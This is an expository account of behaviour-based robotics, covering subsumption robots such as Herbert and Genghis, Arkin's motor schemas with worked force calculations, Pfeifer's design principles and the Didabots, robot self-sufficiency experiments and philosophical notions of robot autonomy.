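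Flynn and Brooks paused work on the robot Allen when they saw how simple its modules were, and the group built the subsumption architecture directly into the hardware of its next robots. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars, each with four infrared sensors that reported only whether something was within a set distance. Their three layers made them avoid obstacles, wander, and follow moving objects. The entire controller fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates. When a car chased something, the obstacle-avoidance layer stopped it just short of a collision, although the avoidance and following layers contained no information about each other.

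Herbert was much more ambitious. It had 24 small processors on board, 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a laser scanner that measured depth up to about 3.7 metres ahead, and an arm. In 1987 it could only avoid obstacles and follow walls. By 1990 Connell had programmed it to wander into people's offices and take empty drink cans from their desks, with 15 behaviours controlling the arm.

Herbert's behaviours did not send messages to each other. Each one connected sensors to a network that determined which commands reached the motors. The program that found cans turned the robot until a can was in front of the arm, but it sent the arm no signal. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started the search when the wheels stopped turning. The arm then moved the hand until the can was between its fingers. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closed.

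Brooks considers this way of coordinating behaviours an advantage because it lets the robot use chance opportunities. If a person handed Herbert a can, it would close its fingers and draw back its arm just as if it had found the can itself. The same reflex would presumably have closed the hand on a pen or a finger. Flynn and Brooks had also planned for Herbert to carry the cans to a collection point, but the 1990 account ends with Herbert holding the can.

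### Walking without a model of the body

A wheeled robot needs only two motors, but Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed about a kilogram, had twelve, one to swing each leg and one to lift it. It had four small processors, its own batteries, and 57 finite state machines. It had sensors for the force on each motor and the tilt of the body, plus two whiskers and six infrared detectors at the front. In *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, Brooks (1989) describes how he built the controller in eight steps without changing any earlier step.

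Each leg needed two state machines for standing up, which held its two motors at set positions. Walking took three more per leg. One put the leg down whenever it was up, another swung it forward whenever it was up, and the third lifted it when triggered. Two more machines served the whole robot. One added up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and moved the legs slightly to bring the sum back to zero. The other sent the triggers in a fixed pattern. Five machines for each of six legs, plus these two, make 32.

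A step begins when a trigger lifts one leg. Because the leg is up, it swings forward. This makes the sum of the angles positive, so the balancing machine sends every leg a command to move back a little. The machine that swings the raised leg forward suppresses this command for that leg. The other five legs are on the ground, and by moving backward they push the body forward. The raised leg then comes down. The pattern of triggers sets the gait. Triggering one leg every 0.4 seconds makes the robot walk with a ripple from back to front, and triggering three legs together every 1.2 seconds makes it walk on alternating tripods, as many insects do.

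With these 32 machines Genghis walked, but it pitched and rolled badly on rough ground. The next addition eased a leg back up when the force on it rose too high, which usually meant the leg had landed on an obstacle. Brooks tested this with a single obstacle 5 centimetres high and recorded the tilt sensors for 12 seconds. The standard deviation of the pitch readings fell from 3.59 to 2.33, and a later addition for steep angles reduced it to 1.92. For the roll readings it fell from 0.62 to 0.45 with the first addition and stayed about the same with the second. This was a very modest test, but it shows that the additions helped without any change to the existing machines.

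The last two steps made Genghis follow people who walked slowly. One machine inhibited the walking triggers unless the infrared detectors had recently registered a moving warm body, so the robot stood still until somebody passed. The other shortened the backward stroke of the legs on the side where the movement was, which turned the robot in that direction. Circuits that moved single legs and received no information about people produced most of this behaviour. Roboticists call this emergence, because the robot's behaviour comes from interacting parts and nobody programmed any one part to produce it.

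### A map made of behaviours

Mataric's robot, Toto, showed that a behaviour-based robot could use a map, despite the objection that this was impossible. It had twelve sonars and a compass. *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* divides Toto's controller into three layers. The lowest layer was a set of reflexes that together made the robot follow the edges of walls and objects. The middle layer recognised landmarks from the way the robot was moving, and the top layer built the map.

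Toto's map was a network of behaviours. Whenever the robot came across a new landmark, such as a wall, a corridor or a patch of clutter, an unused behaviour came to represent that place and was linked to the behaviours for neighbouring places. As the robot moved about, the behaviour for its current location became the most active. To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button on its panel. A signal then spread from the goal through the links until it reached the robot's current location. The signal's route gave the direction to go in, and no part of the program held the whole path.

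All the places on the map compared themselves with the sensor readings at the same time, so finding the current location took no longer on a large map than on a small one. The time to compute the shortest path grew in proportion to the map's size. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, with a marker pen on the robot's base drawing its path on the floor tiles. According to Brooks, Mataric later added behaviours that let Toto find its place on the map after getting lost.

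### What subsumption removes

These robots ran without operator control, except that a person used buttons to choose Toto's destination. They also needed far less preparation of their surroundings than Shakey, with no painted walls or supplied map. Whether they needed off-board support depended on their hardware. Allen needed it for computing, but Herbert and Genghis did not.

Designers still controlled the robots, and in one respect their control grew. Brooks and his colleagues chose every module, wire and threshold. A person could type a new task for Shakey and its planner would work out the actions, whereas a new task for Herbert required someone to write new behaviours. The designer now decided once much of what an operator used to decide from day to day. Toto was freer of its designer in this respect than the others, because it filled in its map from its own travels.

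### Motor schemas

Arkin's motor schemas developed out of potential fields, a method in which the goal pulls on the robot and obstacles push it away, as if they were electric charges. Allen's repulsive forces also came from potential fields. *Conceptual Background*, a student's introduction to these methods, describes motor schemas as a more general version of potential fields that also allows forces to depend on the situation. Each schema is a behaviour with two parts. One processes the sensor readings it needs, and the other calculates a vector whose direction is the way the robot should go and whose length is how strongly it should go that way.

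Arkin writes the response of the whole robot in a general form, which in simplified notation is:

response = C(g₁r₁, g₂r₂, …, gₙrₙ)

Here r₁ is the first behaviour's response to its current sensor readings, and g₁ is its gain, a number that sets the behaviour's weight. C is the coordination function, which combines the weighted responses into one command. In a motor-schema robot, C is vector addition. The controller lays the arrows end to end, and the robot moves in the direction of the total, at a speed that depends on the total's length.

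For avoiding an obstacle at distance d, the length of the arrow is:

push = 0, if d is greater than S

push = g × (S − d) / (S − R), if d is between R and S

The arrow points directly away from the obstacle. S is the distance at which the obstacle starts to repel the robot, and R is a safety margin. As the robot moves in from S to R, the push rises linearly from zero to the full gain. Inside R, Arkin makes the push infinite so that no other behaviour can outweigh it.

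If S is 2 metres, R is 0.5 metres and the gain is 1, an obstacle 1.25 metres to the north-east pushes the robot south-west with a strength of (2 − 1.25) / (2 − 0.5) = 0.5. The push has components of about 0.35 west and 0.35 south. If the goal pulls the robot due east with a strength of 1, the westward component reduces that pull to about 0.65, and the robot heads about 29 degrees south of east. As it passes the obstacle, the direction of the push changes and the robot's course bends back towards the goal.

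In such a controller, the sensors feed a set of schemas. Each schema's output is multiplied by a gain, and a single unit adds the results and sends the sum to the motors. There are no layers and no fixed order of priority. The builder can add a behaviour by connecting another schema to the adding unit, but this may upset the balance of the existing gains.

Like subsumption, motor schemas remove the need for an operator who steers, and the avoidance rule needs only the distance and direction of an obstacle, not a map or a special room. The formulas don't specify where the computer is or where the goal comes from. In Arkin's robots, either a planner above the schemas or a person could supply the goal. Whoever sets the gains has a large influence on what the robot does. If the builder sets them beforehand, the robot is under designer control. If a person adjusts them during a run, that is a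 subtle form of operator control, since changing a few numbers can change how cautiously the robot moves without anybody steering it.

### Choosing one command or blending several

Arkin's general form also describes subsumption if C is a rule that selects one response and discards the others. In the example with the obstacle to the north-east, a robot using this rule would head either due east, following the goal response, or south-west, following the avoidance response. If avoidance took over at a certain distance from the obstacle, the robot would drive east until it reached that distance, turn back, and then turn east again once it was farther away. Blending the two responses gives a course 29 degrees south of east, which takes the robot past the obstacle without this zigzag.

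Blending goes wrong when two commands make sense separately but not together. If one behaviour steers the robot left around a pillar and another, equally strong, steers it right, the sum steers the robot straight at the pillar. A robot that follows only one of them gets past. Choosing is also better when one of the sources is wrong. For Seymour, a robot with several cameras that was under construction in 1990, the MIT group wrote a program that followed moving objects with two unreliable vision routines. One tracked a single blob and often lost it. The other detected motion but was noisy, especially when the robot itself was moving. By switching from one to the other as either failed, the program followed a bin on a string, a plastic flamingo and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. Averaging the two would have included the bad data.

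In practice the two architectures overlap. Allen chose between Avoid and Runaway at the input to Turn, but inside Avoid it added the heading and the repulsive forces as vectors, as Arkin's robots did. Brooks selected between whole commands and blended quantities of the same kind.

Either way, someone has to set the priorities or gains in advance, and this gets harder as behaviours accumulate. In 1990 Brooks listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to work together as one of the unsolved problems for his approach. He also conceded that there was no guarantee beforehand that simple behaviours would combine into a useful whole.

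### Robots that get stuck

A well-known flaw of adding forces is that they can cancel out. If the obstacle in the example is directly ahead of the robot, still 1.25 metres away, and the gain is raised to 2, the obstacle pushes the robot west with a strength of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The goal pulls it east with a strength of 1, so the robot stops short of its goal, although all its behaviours are working correctly.

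This place is called a local minimum because the forces can be pictured as slopes that the robot rolls down like a ball. The goal is the lowest point, but the ball can come to rest in a hollow higher up. A lower gain would not solve the problem. With a gain of 1, the robot would drive on until the push also reached 1, at 0.5 metres, and stop there.

How serious this is depends on the shape of the obstacle. With a narrow post, a small movement to the north gives the push a northward part, which carries the robot further north and round the post. Arkin included a behaviour that adds a small random arrow to start such movements, though sensor noise may be enough by itself. A long wall across the robot's path is worse, because the push stays the same when the robot steps to the side. In a dead end with walls on three sides, the side walls push the robot back to the middle whenever it drifts.

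Allen also got stuck. A sonar error sometimes made it choose a goal on the far side of a wall. It drove towards the wall until the pull of the goal nearly equalled the push from the wall, and Avoid ignored the small remaining movement. Whenlook then detected that the robot was idle and started searching for another corridor. This got Allen moving again, but if the search had produced the same false goal, the robot would have returned to the wall.

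A dead end can also trap a robot that chooses one behaviour at a time, even though it has no forces to cancel out. It drives towards the goal, turns away from the wall, and heads for the goal again as soon as the wall is out of range. In both designs, the robot gets stuck because it responds to what is near it now and keeps no record that it has already tried this way. A map such as Toto's can supply that record, as can the planners that roboticists later put on top of the behaviours. Without either, the robot may need a person to turn it round.

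## Design principles for autonomous robots

Subsumption and motor schemas determine how the commands of several behaviours reach the motors, but not which behaviours, sensors and body a robot should have. Brooks and Pfeifer each drew up a short list of principles to guide these choices, and the lists overlap a good deal. Pfeifer warned that his principles make sense only for someone who wants to understand intelligence, and that an engineer would need different ones. In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, however, Pfeifer and Bongard recommended such principles as convenient rules of thumb for building robots.

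### The world as its own model

In 1991 Brooks arranged his ideas under four headings: situatedness, embodiment, intelligence and emergence. A situated robot acts on what it senses around it at the moment, whereas a classical problem-solving program works on a description that somebody has given it. In practice, this means avoiding a central stored model and having the robot take a new reading whenever it needs a fact. Brooks's slogan for this was that the world is its own best model. He points out that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the difficulty is sensing the right part of it often enough.

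In 1961 Heinrich Ernst programmed a mechanical hand by specifying how its sensor readings should change, and the computer moved the hand to produce those changes. Brooks cites this as an early case of a machine that could locate a block by sensing it, and so did not need to store its coordinates. He also doubts that a complete model of the world would help much, since something inside the robot would still have to examine the model and decide what to do.

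A robot also has to keep its model of the world up to date as the world changes, which philosophers and computer scientists call the frame problem. Pfeifer illustrates it with a story by Daniel Dennett in which a robot has to get its battery out of a room that contains a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon with the battery on it, but the bomb is on the same wagon. A second robot works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but its bomb goes off while it is still listing the irrelevant ones.

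A situated robot skips all this deduction, because it can sense whether the bomb is still beside it. But it can sense this only after it has moved the wagon, which may be too late. The world is therefore a poor model for predicting what will happen next, although it is a good model of the present.

When situated robots store information, as Toto did, they usually do so in terms of their own position and activity. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote a program named Pengi that played a video game with hostile bees. Pengi had an entry for whichever bee was currently chasing it, whether or not this was the same bee as two minutes earlier, and kept no record of each individual bee.

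Situatedness is mainly meant to let robots work in surroundings that nobody has prepared for them. Brooks wanted his robots to work equally well when visitors or cleaners walked through, when somebody moved the furniture, when the light changed and when the sensors drifted. He admitted one exception, an artificial lunar surface that his group built to test small planetary rovers. The designer still has influence through the choice of what to sense. For example, Agre and Chapman decided that what mattered about a bee was whether it was chasing. Brooks writes that a designer who works this way is "forced to make everything explicit", because every goal must end in a physical action and all knowledge must come from physical sensors.

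### A body of its own

The principle of embodiment is that builders should test their ideas on physical robots. One reason Brooks gives is that a simulation is too easy to get right by accident, because its author also decides how noisy the sensors are and how reliably the wheels turn. His group found that the puzzles that seemed to require reasoning rarely came up on real robots, while perception and movement, which had looked easy, proved very difficult. They therefore tested each robot from the first day in the most complex surroundings it would ever have to face. Brooks concedes that a builder can still cheat by simplifying the surroundings, perhaps without noticing.

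The other reason is the symbol grounding problem, which concerns how symbols get their meaning. A price in a shop's database means something because the people who use the database know what prices are. Pfeifer argues that once nobody is there to interpret the symbols, their meaning has to come from the robot's own interactions with the world. A robot that needs an interpreter still depends on a person while it runs, even if that person does not steer it, and embodiment is supposed to end that dependence.

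Brooks's laboratory also took embodiment to mean that the robot should carry its own computers, as Herbert and Genghis did. This considerably limited the computing power available. Connell plotted data from many mobile robots and found that they had roughly one watt of electrical power for computing per pound of total weight.

*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for artificial intelligence research. It proposes using real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and require less specialised skill. This is a good argument against requiring everyone who studies intelligence to use robots. It has less force for someone who wants to build a robot, because experiments in software cannot show whether the robot can get through a doorway.

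### Simon's ant

Brooks's third idea is that intelligence depends on how a creature and its surroundings interact. It goes back to a parable that the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon published in 1969. Billing's *Cognitive Perspectives on Robot Behavior* retells the parable, in which an ant takes a winding path across a beach. The ant may be following quite simple rules, and the twists may come from the pebbles and ridges in its way, but an observer who traces the path may credit the ant with a complicated method of navigation.

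Pfeifer uses the term "frame-of-reference problem" for the mistake of confusing the behaviour an observer sees with the mechanism inside an animal or robot. The creature and its surroundings together produce the behaviour, so an observer cannot simply infer the mechanism from the path the creature takes.

Herbert, a robot that collected drink cans, had no planner or map and stored nothing for longer than three seconds. Many observers nevertheless thought it was planning its path and using a map, because it returned to its starting point after picking up a can. It followed rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", with one set for the way out and another for the way back. The distance between its fingers determined which set applied, because the fingers were further apart when they held a can. Brooks had chosen the robot's task, and Connell had worked out the rules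 so that the second set would reverse the first fairly reliably. Connell had therefore done much of the apparent planning himself.

The parable does not prove that the ant is simple, because a complicated mechanism could also produce a complicated path. One test would be to put the ant on a smooth, empty table. If the path straightened, most of its complexity came from the beach.

Before programming a result directly, a builder should look for a simple rule that will produce it in the robot's surroundings. This gives the designer less control over the details, because the surroundings help determine the robot's path. It also gives influence to anyone who can change those surroundings, as two people did when they herded the robot Allen through doorways.

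### Complete robots with parallel parts

Pfeifer starts from the complete agent, a robot that has to do everything it needs to operate. His model was Toda's imaginary collector of uranium ore, which has to avoid obstacles, recognise ore and keep itself running without being told which patterns in its sensor readings matter. The builder should therefore construct the whole robot, however crude, before perfecting any single ability.

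Pfeifer uses NETtalk, an artificial neural network that learned to pronounce written English, to show what can go wrong otherwise. Some units in the trained network became active for vowels but not for consonants. People called this emergent, as if the network had discovered the difference by itself. But the designers had described each sound by a list of features, and only about 5 per cent of the features they used for vowels also occurred in consonants, so the distinction was already largely present in the training examples. Even a network that sorts examples without being given answers depends on a person to select them. A complete robot has no such prepared set, because its own movements produce the sensor readings it learns from. This removes one form of designer control, though the designer still decides that the robot should look for uranium.

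Under the principle of parallel, loosely coupled processes, a robot's controller consists of many simple processes that run at the same time and affect each other only slightly, as in subsumption. Genghis walked without a central model of its body, which makes it a good counterexample, at least for walking, to the classical objection that such a robot could not act coherently without a central part. Brooks also points to patients with brain damage who have trouble with simple conscious tasks using their fingers but can still thread a needle or play the piano. A single central controller for the fingers could hardly fail in that way. Removing the central planner also removes the need for somebody to supply a model and a formal goal, but the designer still decides which processes affect which others, and how strongly.

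### Matching the senses to the body

Recognising objects is hard partly because the same object produces different sensor readings as distance, angle and lighting change. A classical vision program tries to match each picture to a stored description. Under Pfeifer's principle of sensory-motor coordination, a robot should use its own movements to tell objects apart. As it drives round a peg or closes a gripper on it, its sensor and motor readings change together in a regular way.

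These regularities reduce the number of quantities that vary independently. In Billing's example, a robot with eight proximity sensors and two separately driven wheels has ten quantities to deal with, and a small camera with 100 by 100 pixels adds 10,000 more. Few combinations of all these values occur while a robot circles a peg, so it has much less to learn. The robot can then form categories of objects without a list from the designer. The designer still has to provide the reflexes that make the robot approach or grasp an object.

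Ecological balance is the principle that a robot's sensors, motors and processing power should match. Pfeifer describes researchers who get bored with Khepera, a small robot with two motors and a few infrared sensors. They add a camera, hoping for more interesting experiments such as navigation by landmarks. Pfeifer predicts that they will be disappointed, because the robot can still only drive and turn and so will not form much more interesting categories. He thinks they should have added a gripper or an arm as well. His example of a balanced design is Cog, Brooks's human-shaped robot, whose two-camera eyes came with a movable head and an elaborate arm and hand.

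Pfeifer takes the principle of balance too far. The road-following vehicles of the 1980s had only steering and speed to control, but they still needed a camera to work. A camera could also help Khepera find a landmark, which was the researchers' original goal. The principle is safer as a warning against buying sensors whose data the robot cannot use. Following it lets the robot work with a smaller computer and makes it less likely to depend on one in another room. But there is no formula for balance, so the designer has to judge it.

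### Cheap design and redundancy

Billing summarises cheap design as exploiting the physics of the robot's ecological niche, meaning the surroundings and task for which it is built. If floors are flat, an indoor robot can have wheels and does not need a program for placing its feet. Pfeifer and Bongard likewise deny that a fast-running robot must have fast electronics. Cheap design reduces the need for off-board computing, because physical interactions replace some of the computation, but it also ties the robot to its niche. The wheeled robot can cross a flat floor without an operator but will need one at a staircase. Its designer relies on people having made the floor flat, even if they did not prepare the building specially for the robot.

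Redundancy means giving a robot more than one way to do a task. Brooks's robot Seymour, for example, switched between two vision routines. Brooks also suggests that a wall-following robot could manage with only two of its three sonars giving readings within the right range at any moment. Redundancy is meant to keep the robot working without a person having to step in whenever something goes wrong. It conflicts with cheap design, since spare sensors and routines add weight and use power. The designer has to decide which failures are worth guarding against, and the robot has no protection against failures nobody anticipated.

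### Values

A robot that learns needs a way to distinguish good results from bad ones. Pfeifer's value principle is that the builder should give the robot a basis for doing this and let it work out the details. Pfeifer describes a rubbish-collecting robot that must learn to pick up small pegs and leave large ones alone. It starts with three reflexes: turning away from objects, turning towards an object, and grasping when something has been at its side for a while. When it picks up a peg, an internal value signal strengthens whatever led to the success. Large pegs never produce the signal, because the robot cannot lift them. The robot thus learns to tell small pegs from large ones without a program that measures them.

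The signal is an explicit value because part of the controller represents it. The reflexes embody implicit values. For example, the builder gave the robot the turning-away reflex to prevent damage, but nothing in the robot represents damage.

Maes and Brooks (1990) had already tried something similar with a six-legged robot. Each leg had its own behaviours, and these had to learn when to become active. When the robot fell, a switch on its belly closed, and this counted as a bad result. After about 20 trials per leg, which took a minute or two, the legs went from flailing to the alternating tripod gait that Brooks had wired into Genghis by hand.

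No one specified the robot's gait, so its designers had less control over how it walked, but they still had complete control over what counted as success. If its feedback switch had been on its back, the robot might have learned to lie down. Under the value principle, designers therefore choose the standard for judging actions rather than the actions themselves. Some critics deny that a robot whose standards come from its designers is autonomous at all.

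### The Didabots

The best-known illustration of these ideas comes from Pfeifer's laboratory in Zurich, where researchers put small robots called Didabots into a walled arena with cubes scattered at random over the floor. Pfeifer reports that as the robots drove around, the cubes gradually collected in clusters. By the end there were only two clusters, plus some cubes along the walls.

People who watched the robots often said they were cleaning up, or trying to get the cubes into heaps. Pfeifer accepts the first as a description from the outside, but he objects to the word "trying" in the second because the researchers had programmed the robots only to avoid obstacles.

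A Didabot pushed cubes because of where its sensors were. It used only two, one at the front left and one at the front right, each with a range of about 20 centimetres. It normally drove forward, turning right when the left sensor detected something and left when the right sensor did. A cube straight ahead fell in the gap between the sensors, so neither registered a reflection and the robot drove on, pushing the cube along.

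The robot kept pushing the cube until the cube slipped off to the side and was lost, or until another cube came within range of the robot's left or right sensor. In the second case, the robot turned away, as its program required, and left the first cube beside the second. Two cubes together made it more likely that a robot would leave a third beside them, so clusters tended to grow. The robots did not need to exchange messages, because each changed the arrangement of cubes that the others met.

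This mechanism also implies that a robot with one of its two sensors pointing straight ahead would detect the cube in front of it and turn away before touching it. It would push hardly any cubes, and the heaps would not form, although its program would still be the same obstacle-avoidance rule. Cubes too wide for the gap would have the same effect. The heaps thus depend on a match between sensor position and cube size, both of which a person chose.

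Pfeifer concludes that one can build a cleaning robot without programming any representation of cleaning into it; only the designer needs to have the task in mind. The Didabots are a very convincing demonstration of cheap design but a more mixed one of autonomy. Nobody steered them and they needed no map, but they worked in an arena prepared with loose cubes of the right size, much as Shakey's rooms were prepared. The same robots would probably be unable to tidy a room full of chairs and shoes.

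### Emergence without a recipe

The heaps are also an example of emergence, Brooks's fourth heading. He says that the modules in a classical robot have functions such as perception and planning, and that actions such as avoiding an obstacle emerge when the modules work together. In a behaviour-based robot, the modules produce the actions, and functions such as planning emerge from their combination. Brooks admits that this contrast is simplified, because classical robots had seldom been out in the world long enough to show much emergent action, and because it is often hard to tell which behaviour produced a given movement in a behaviour-based robot.

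Emergence appeals to designers because a few simple rules can produce a result that would be laborious to specify. However, the computer designer Danny Hillis (1988) argues that emergence in itself gives no guidance on how to construct an intelligent system and no insight into why it would work. The Didabots support his second claim, because the gap between their sensors explains the heaps and the word "emergence" adds nothing to that explanation. Brooks also relied on craft. In a passage that Jordanous quotes, he says that careful design of simple behaviours and their interactions can often produce useful emergent properties.

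Billing regards this dependence on craft as the main weakness of the approach. Reactive robots that perform complicated tasks are usually handmade for that one task, so he sees them more as "cute examples of clever design than solutions to a real problem". He also notes that engineers like to test each module separately before assembling a system, but an emergent property by definition does not appear in the modules alone. For example, testing a Didabot's steering rule in an empty arena would show only that the robot avoids walls.

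### Proving that a behaviour works

Brooks saw that builders would need something better than trial and error. In his 1990 paper on complete creatures, he asked them to demonstrate or prove that a robot's program achieves its task, which he called convergence. Builders would specify the initial conditions and the range of possible surroundings, then show that within these limits the robot is certain to follow a wall, for example, rather than wander off and get lost.

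He proposed to state the task in terms of sensor readings, as in his version of wall-following. A robot approaches an electrical outlet correctly to recharge if the outlet appears in every camera picture and its image never shrinks from one picture to the next and grows at some minimum rate. The person doing the proof takes a possible reading, lists every situation that could have caused it, and calculates what the robot would do in each situation and what readings could follow. If all of those readings are within the permitted range, the proof succeeds for the original reading.

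Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the image of the outlet has a width in pixels of

width = 40 / distance in metres

and the camera may be wrong by 2 pixels either way. A reading of 20 then means that the true width is between 18 and 22 pixels, so the outlet is between about 1.82 and 2.22 metres away. If the program moves the robot forward half a metre, the distance will be between 1.32 and 1.72 metres. The true width will be at least 23.2 pixels, and even with the largest error the next reading will be above 21. The image is certain to grow. If the robot moves only 10 centimetres, the outlet may still be 2.12 metres away, and the next reading could be as low as 16.9. The proof fails, and the builder learns that the robot has to take longer steps between pictures.

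All the reasoning about errors takes place before the robot runs, so the robot, unlike Shakey, does not have to keep an estimate of its uncertainty. But the proof covers only the situations its author listed. If a person steps between the camera and the outlet, it no longer applies unless the author thought of that. Such a proof also covers only one behaviour, while Brooks wanted the whole robot to avoid flickering between incompatible actions, to recharge when its batteries were low and not when they were full, and to get its long-term job done. He admitted that there were no tools for working out in advance what conflicts might arise when a builder combined behaviours. He noted that animals have this trouble too, and that when two appropriate actions conflict, an animal sometimes does a third that is out of place.

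Groups of robots add further unknowns. Brooks asked whether ten robots working for an hour would achieve the same as one robot working for ten hours, and whether some tasks need a minimum number of robots. For the Didabots, the answer is not obvious even to someone who knows their program. More robots push more cubes, but they presumably also get in each other's way, since a robot that detects another turns aside and may leave its cube in the open.

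Predictions about them are probabilistic and apply to the group. According to Pfeifer, one can say with high certainty that one or two clusters will form in an arena of the right proportions, but not exactly where. That is enough for tidying a floor, but not if one corner of the arena has to stay clear, for example because it contains the door. The designer would then have to add a behaviour for that corner and test the whole group again, because the addition might change how the clusters form.

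A robot can be predictable without being less autonomous, although Pfeifer and Scheier's account implies otherwise. A robot that has been proven to reach its power outlet needs no more help getting there than it did before the proof. Its owner also knows that nobody will have to rescue it, and freedom from an operator was supposed to remove the need for such help.

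## Stricter notions: self-sufficiency, own goals and self-maintenance

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low can clean the same flat for months with nobody steering it. It nearly meets Bekey's definition of autonomy as freedom from external control. Many biologists, philosophers and roboticists think autonomy requires more. Some think an autonomous robot should keep itself fuelled and in working order. Others think it should make its own rules, have its own goals, or even produce and maintain its own body.

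### Work, find fuel, refuel

David McFarland and Tom Bösser discussed how robots get fuel in their book *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots* (1993). Like an animal, a robot that has to last goes through a cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. It is self-sufficient if it can keep this cycle going without building up an energy deficit from which it cannot recover.

McFarland treats self-sufficiency and autonomy as separate properties, and a robot can have either without the other. A robot whose program makes every decision but which cannot recharge itself is free of an operator only until its battery is empty and somebody has to recharge it. The solar-powered Mars rovers collected their own energy for years, but people on Earth sent them their tasks.

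To stay self-sufficient, a robot has to meet two conditions:

energy gained at the dock ≥ energy used for working + energy used for finding the dock

charge left when the search begins ≥ power used × longest search time

Suppose a vacuum cleaner has a 50 watt-hour battery, uses 25 watts and may need up to 20 minutes to find its dock. It must start back with at least 8.3 watt-hours left, which allows about 100 minutes of cleaning. If the builder reserves only enough charge for the average search of 8 minutes, the robot can clean for 112 minutes but runs flat whenever the search takes longer than average. If somebody shuts the door to the room with the dock, the robot runs flat with either reserve.

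Walter's tortoises managed the cycle of exploring and recharging around 1950 without any calculation. As Emmeche (2001) describes in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, the charging hutch had a bright light inside. A tortoise with a full battery approached the light from far away, but close up the brightness made it turn aside and explore again. As the battery ran down, the amplifier behind the light sensor eventually became less sensitive. The light then no longer turned the tortoise away, so it drove in and touched the charger.

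### The robot arena in Brussels

The Lego robots in Brussels also found their charging station by its lamp. When the rod on top of a robot touched the station, a switch closed and the robot stood still until its battery was full or the station ran out of energy. This worked so well that Steels asks why a robot should ever come out again if staying inside would keep it running forever.

He and McFarland therefore gave the robots work to do. They put boxes in the arena containing lamps that drew on the same energy supply as the station. Steels (1995), in *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems*, calls these lamps parasites. When all the lamps were fully lit, too little energy was left for recharging. A robot could dim a lamp by pushing against its box, which left more energy for the station, but after a while the lamp grew bright again.

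To make a robot push boxes, the researchers had to add only one behaviour, which steered it towards the infrared light the boxes gave off. None of its behaviours was a program for pushing boxes. The robot zigzagged up to a box, and then bumped into it, backed away and returned, as it did at the side of the charging station. It kept doing this until the light dimmed and no longer attracted it.

The robot also had to divide its time between the boxes and the station. As its battery emptied, a variable rose and made the robot respond more strongly to the station's lamp. The variable did not switch off the other behaviours, so the robot could still push a box it passed on its way to recharge.

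Nobody could calculate beforehand how much pushing would be enough, because it depended on how the batteries behaved and how long a robot took to reach the station from wherever it was. So each robot adjusted a number that set how strongly the boxes attracted it. It lowered the number slightly if its battery was full and the station still had energy left, and raised it if the energy ran out before the battery was full. These adjustments gradually fitted the robot's cycle to the arena.

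The researchers were surprised to find that two robots in the arena sometimes shared the work equally, but sometimes one did twice as much as the other. Steels explains how this could happen between robots with the same program. If robot A happens to work a little less in one cycle, B finds too little energy and works more in the next. A then finds more energy than it needs and works even less. The process has a limit, because if B worked so much that it ran out of energy, A would soon run out as well. The learning rule could not correct the inequality because it responded only to the energy in the station, not to how much work the other robot had done.

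These robots had no operator and fetched their own energy, but people had prepared their surroundings thoroughly. The researchers built the station, marked it with a lamp and created the shortage that made the work necessary. In the 1995 version, they also made it impossible for one robot to survive alone. That year they showed the arena over the internet during the Ars Electronica festival, and they considered letting people anywhere in the world change some of its settings. Someone who reduced the flow of energy could have made the robots work harder without sending them any commands.

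Self-sufficiency matters to autonomy because whoever supplies a robot's fuel has some control over it, and because a robot that often needs rescuing does not run for extended periods, as Bekey's definition requires. Still, the connection is limited, since self-sufficiency concerns how long a robot can keep going and not who decides what it does. A person who faints from hunger, for example, is not under anyone else's control as a result. It is fair to count a robot as self-sufficient if it fetches its own energy, even when the electricity comes from a power station, since animals do not make their own food either.

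The vacuum cleaner passes this test for electricity. It is less able to maintain itself, because its owner has to cut the hair out of its brushes and replace its worn-out battery.

### Following rules and making them

The word autonomy comes from the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law, and the Greeks applied it to cities that governed themselves. Its opposite is heteronomy, or control from outside. The roboticist Tim Smithers begins *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* (1997) by noting how widely researchers used the word autonomous for systems, agents and robots. He and Steels wanted to bring it closer to its Greek meaning by distinguishing between following laws and making them. A governor keeps a steam engine at a set speed, but an engineer chose that speed. A machine that was autonomous in their sense would both develop the rules by which it regulates itself and follow them.

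This is much stricter than Smithers's 1992 definition, which Froese and colleagues quote. Smithers required only that a system carry out particular tasks reliably and robustly in particular real environments, which a well-made governor does.

The Brussels robots were partly autonomous. Nobody told them how much to work, and two of them came to divide the labour unequally, which their designers did not expect. But the designers had written the rule for adjusting the workload, and the robots could not change it.

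Artificial evolution gives a robot's makers less say over its rules. *Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) describes experiments by Dave Cliff, Inman Harvey and Phil Husbands with simulated insect-like robots. The network that controlled each robot changed over many generations as the program kept the variants that did best. If a robot did not need its whiskers for the task, their connections could disappear and its eyes could take over that part of the network. If one eye was enough, the other could lose its connection. The researchers did not plan these changes, but they did choose the task.

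A system that makes rules must have a procedure for making them. Either someone gave it that procedure, or it made the procedure using another one, so however far back one goes, some rule always seems to come from outside. By this reasoning, the citizens of Athens did not make their own laws, because they had inherited the customs by which they debated and voted.

The best solution is to treat law-making as a matter of degree, as Boden does. She begins with two intuitions that seem to conflict. People tend to think that a creature lacks autonomy if its surroundings determine each response, while builders of behaviour-based robots tend to think that it lacks autonomy if it carries out a plan that somebody put inside it. Both can be right on Boden's scale of autonomy, because it measures how much the creature itself shapes what directs it. We can then ask which of a robot's rules its own experience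 can change.

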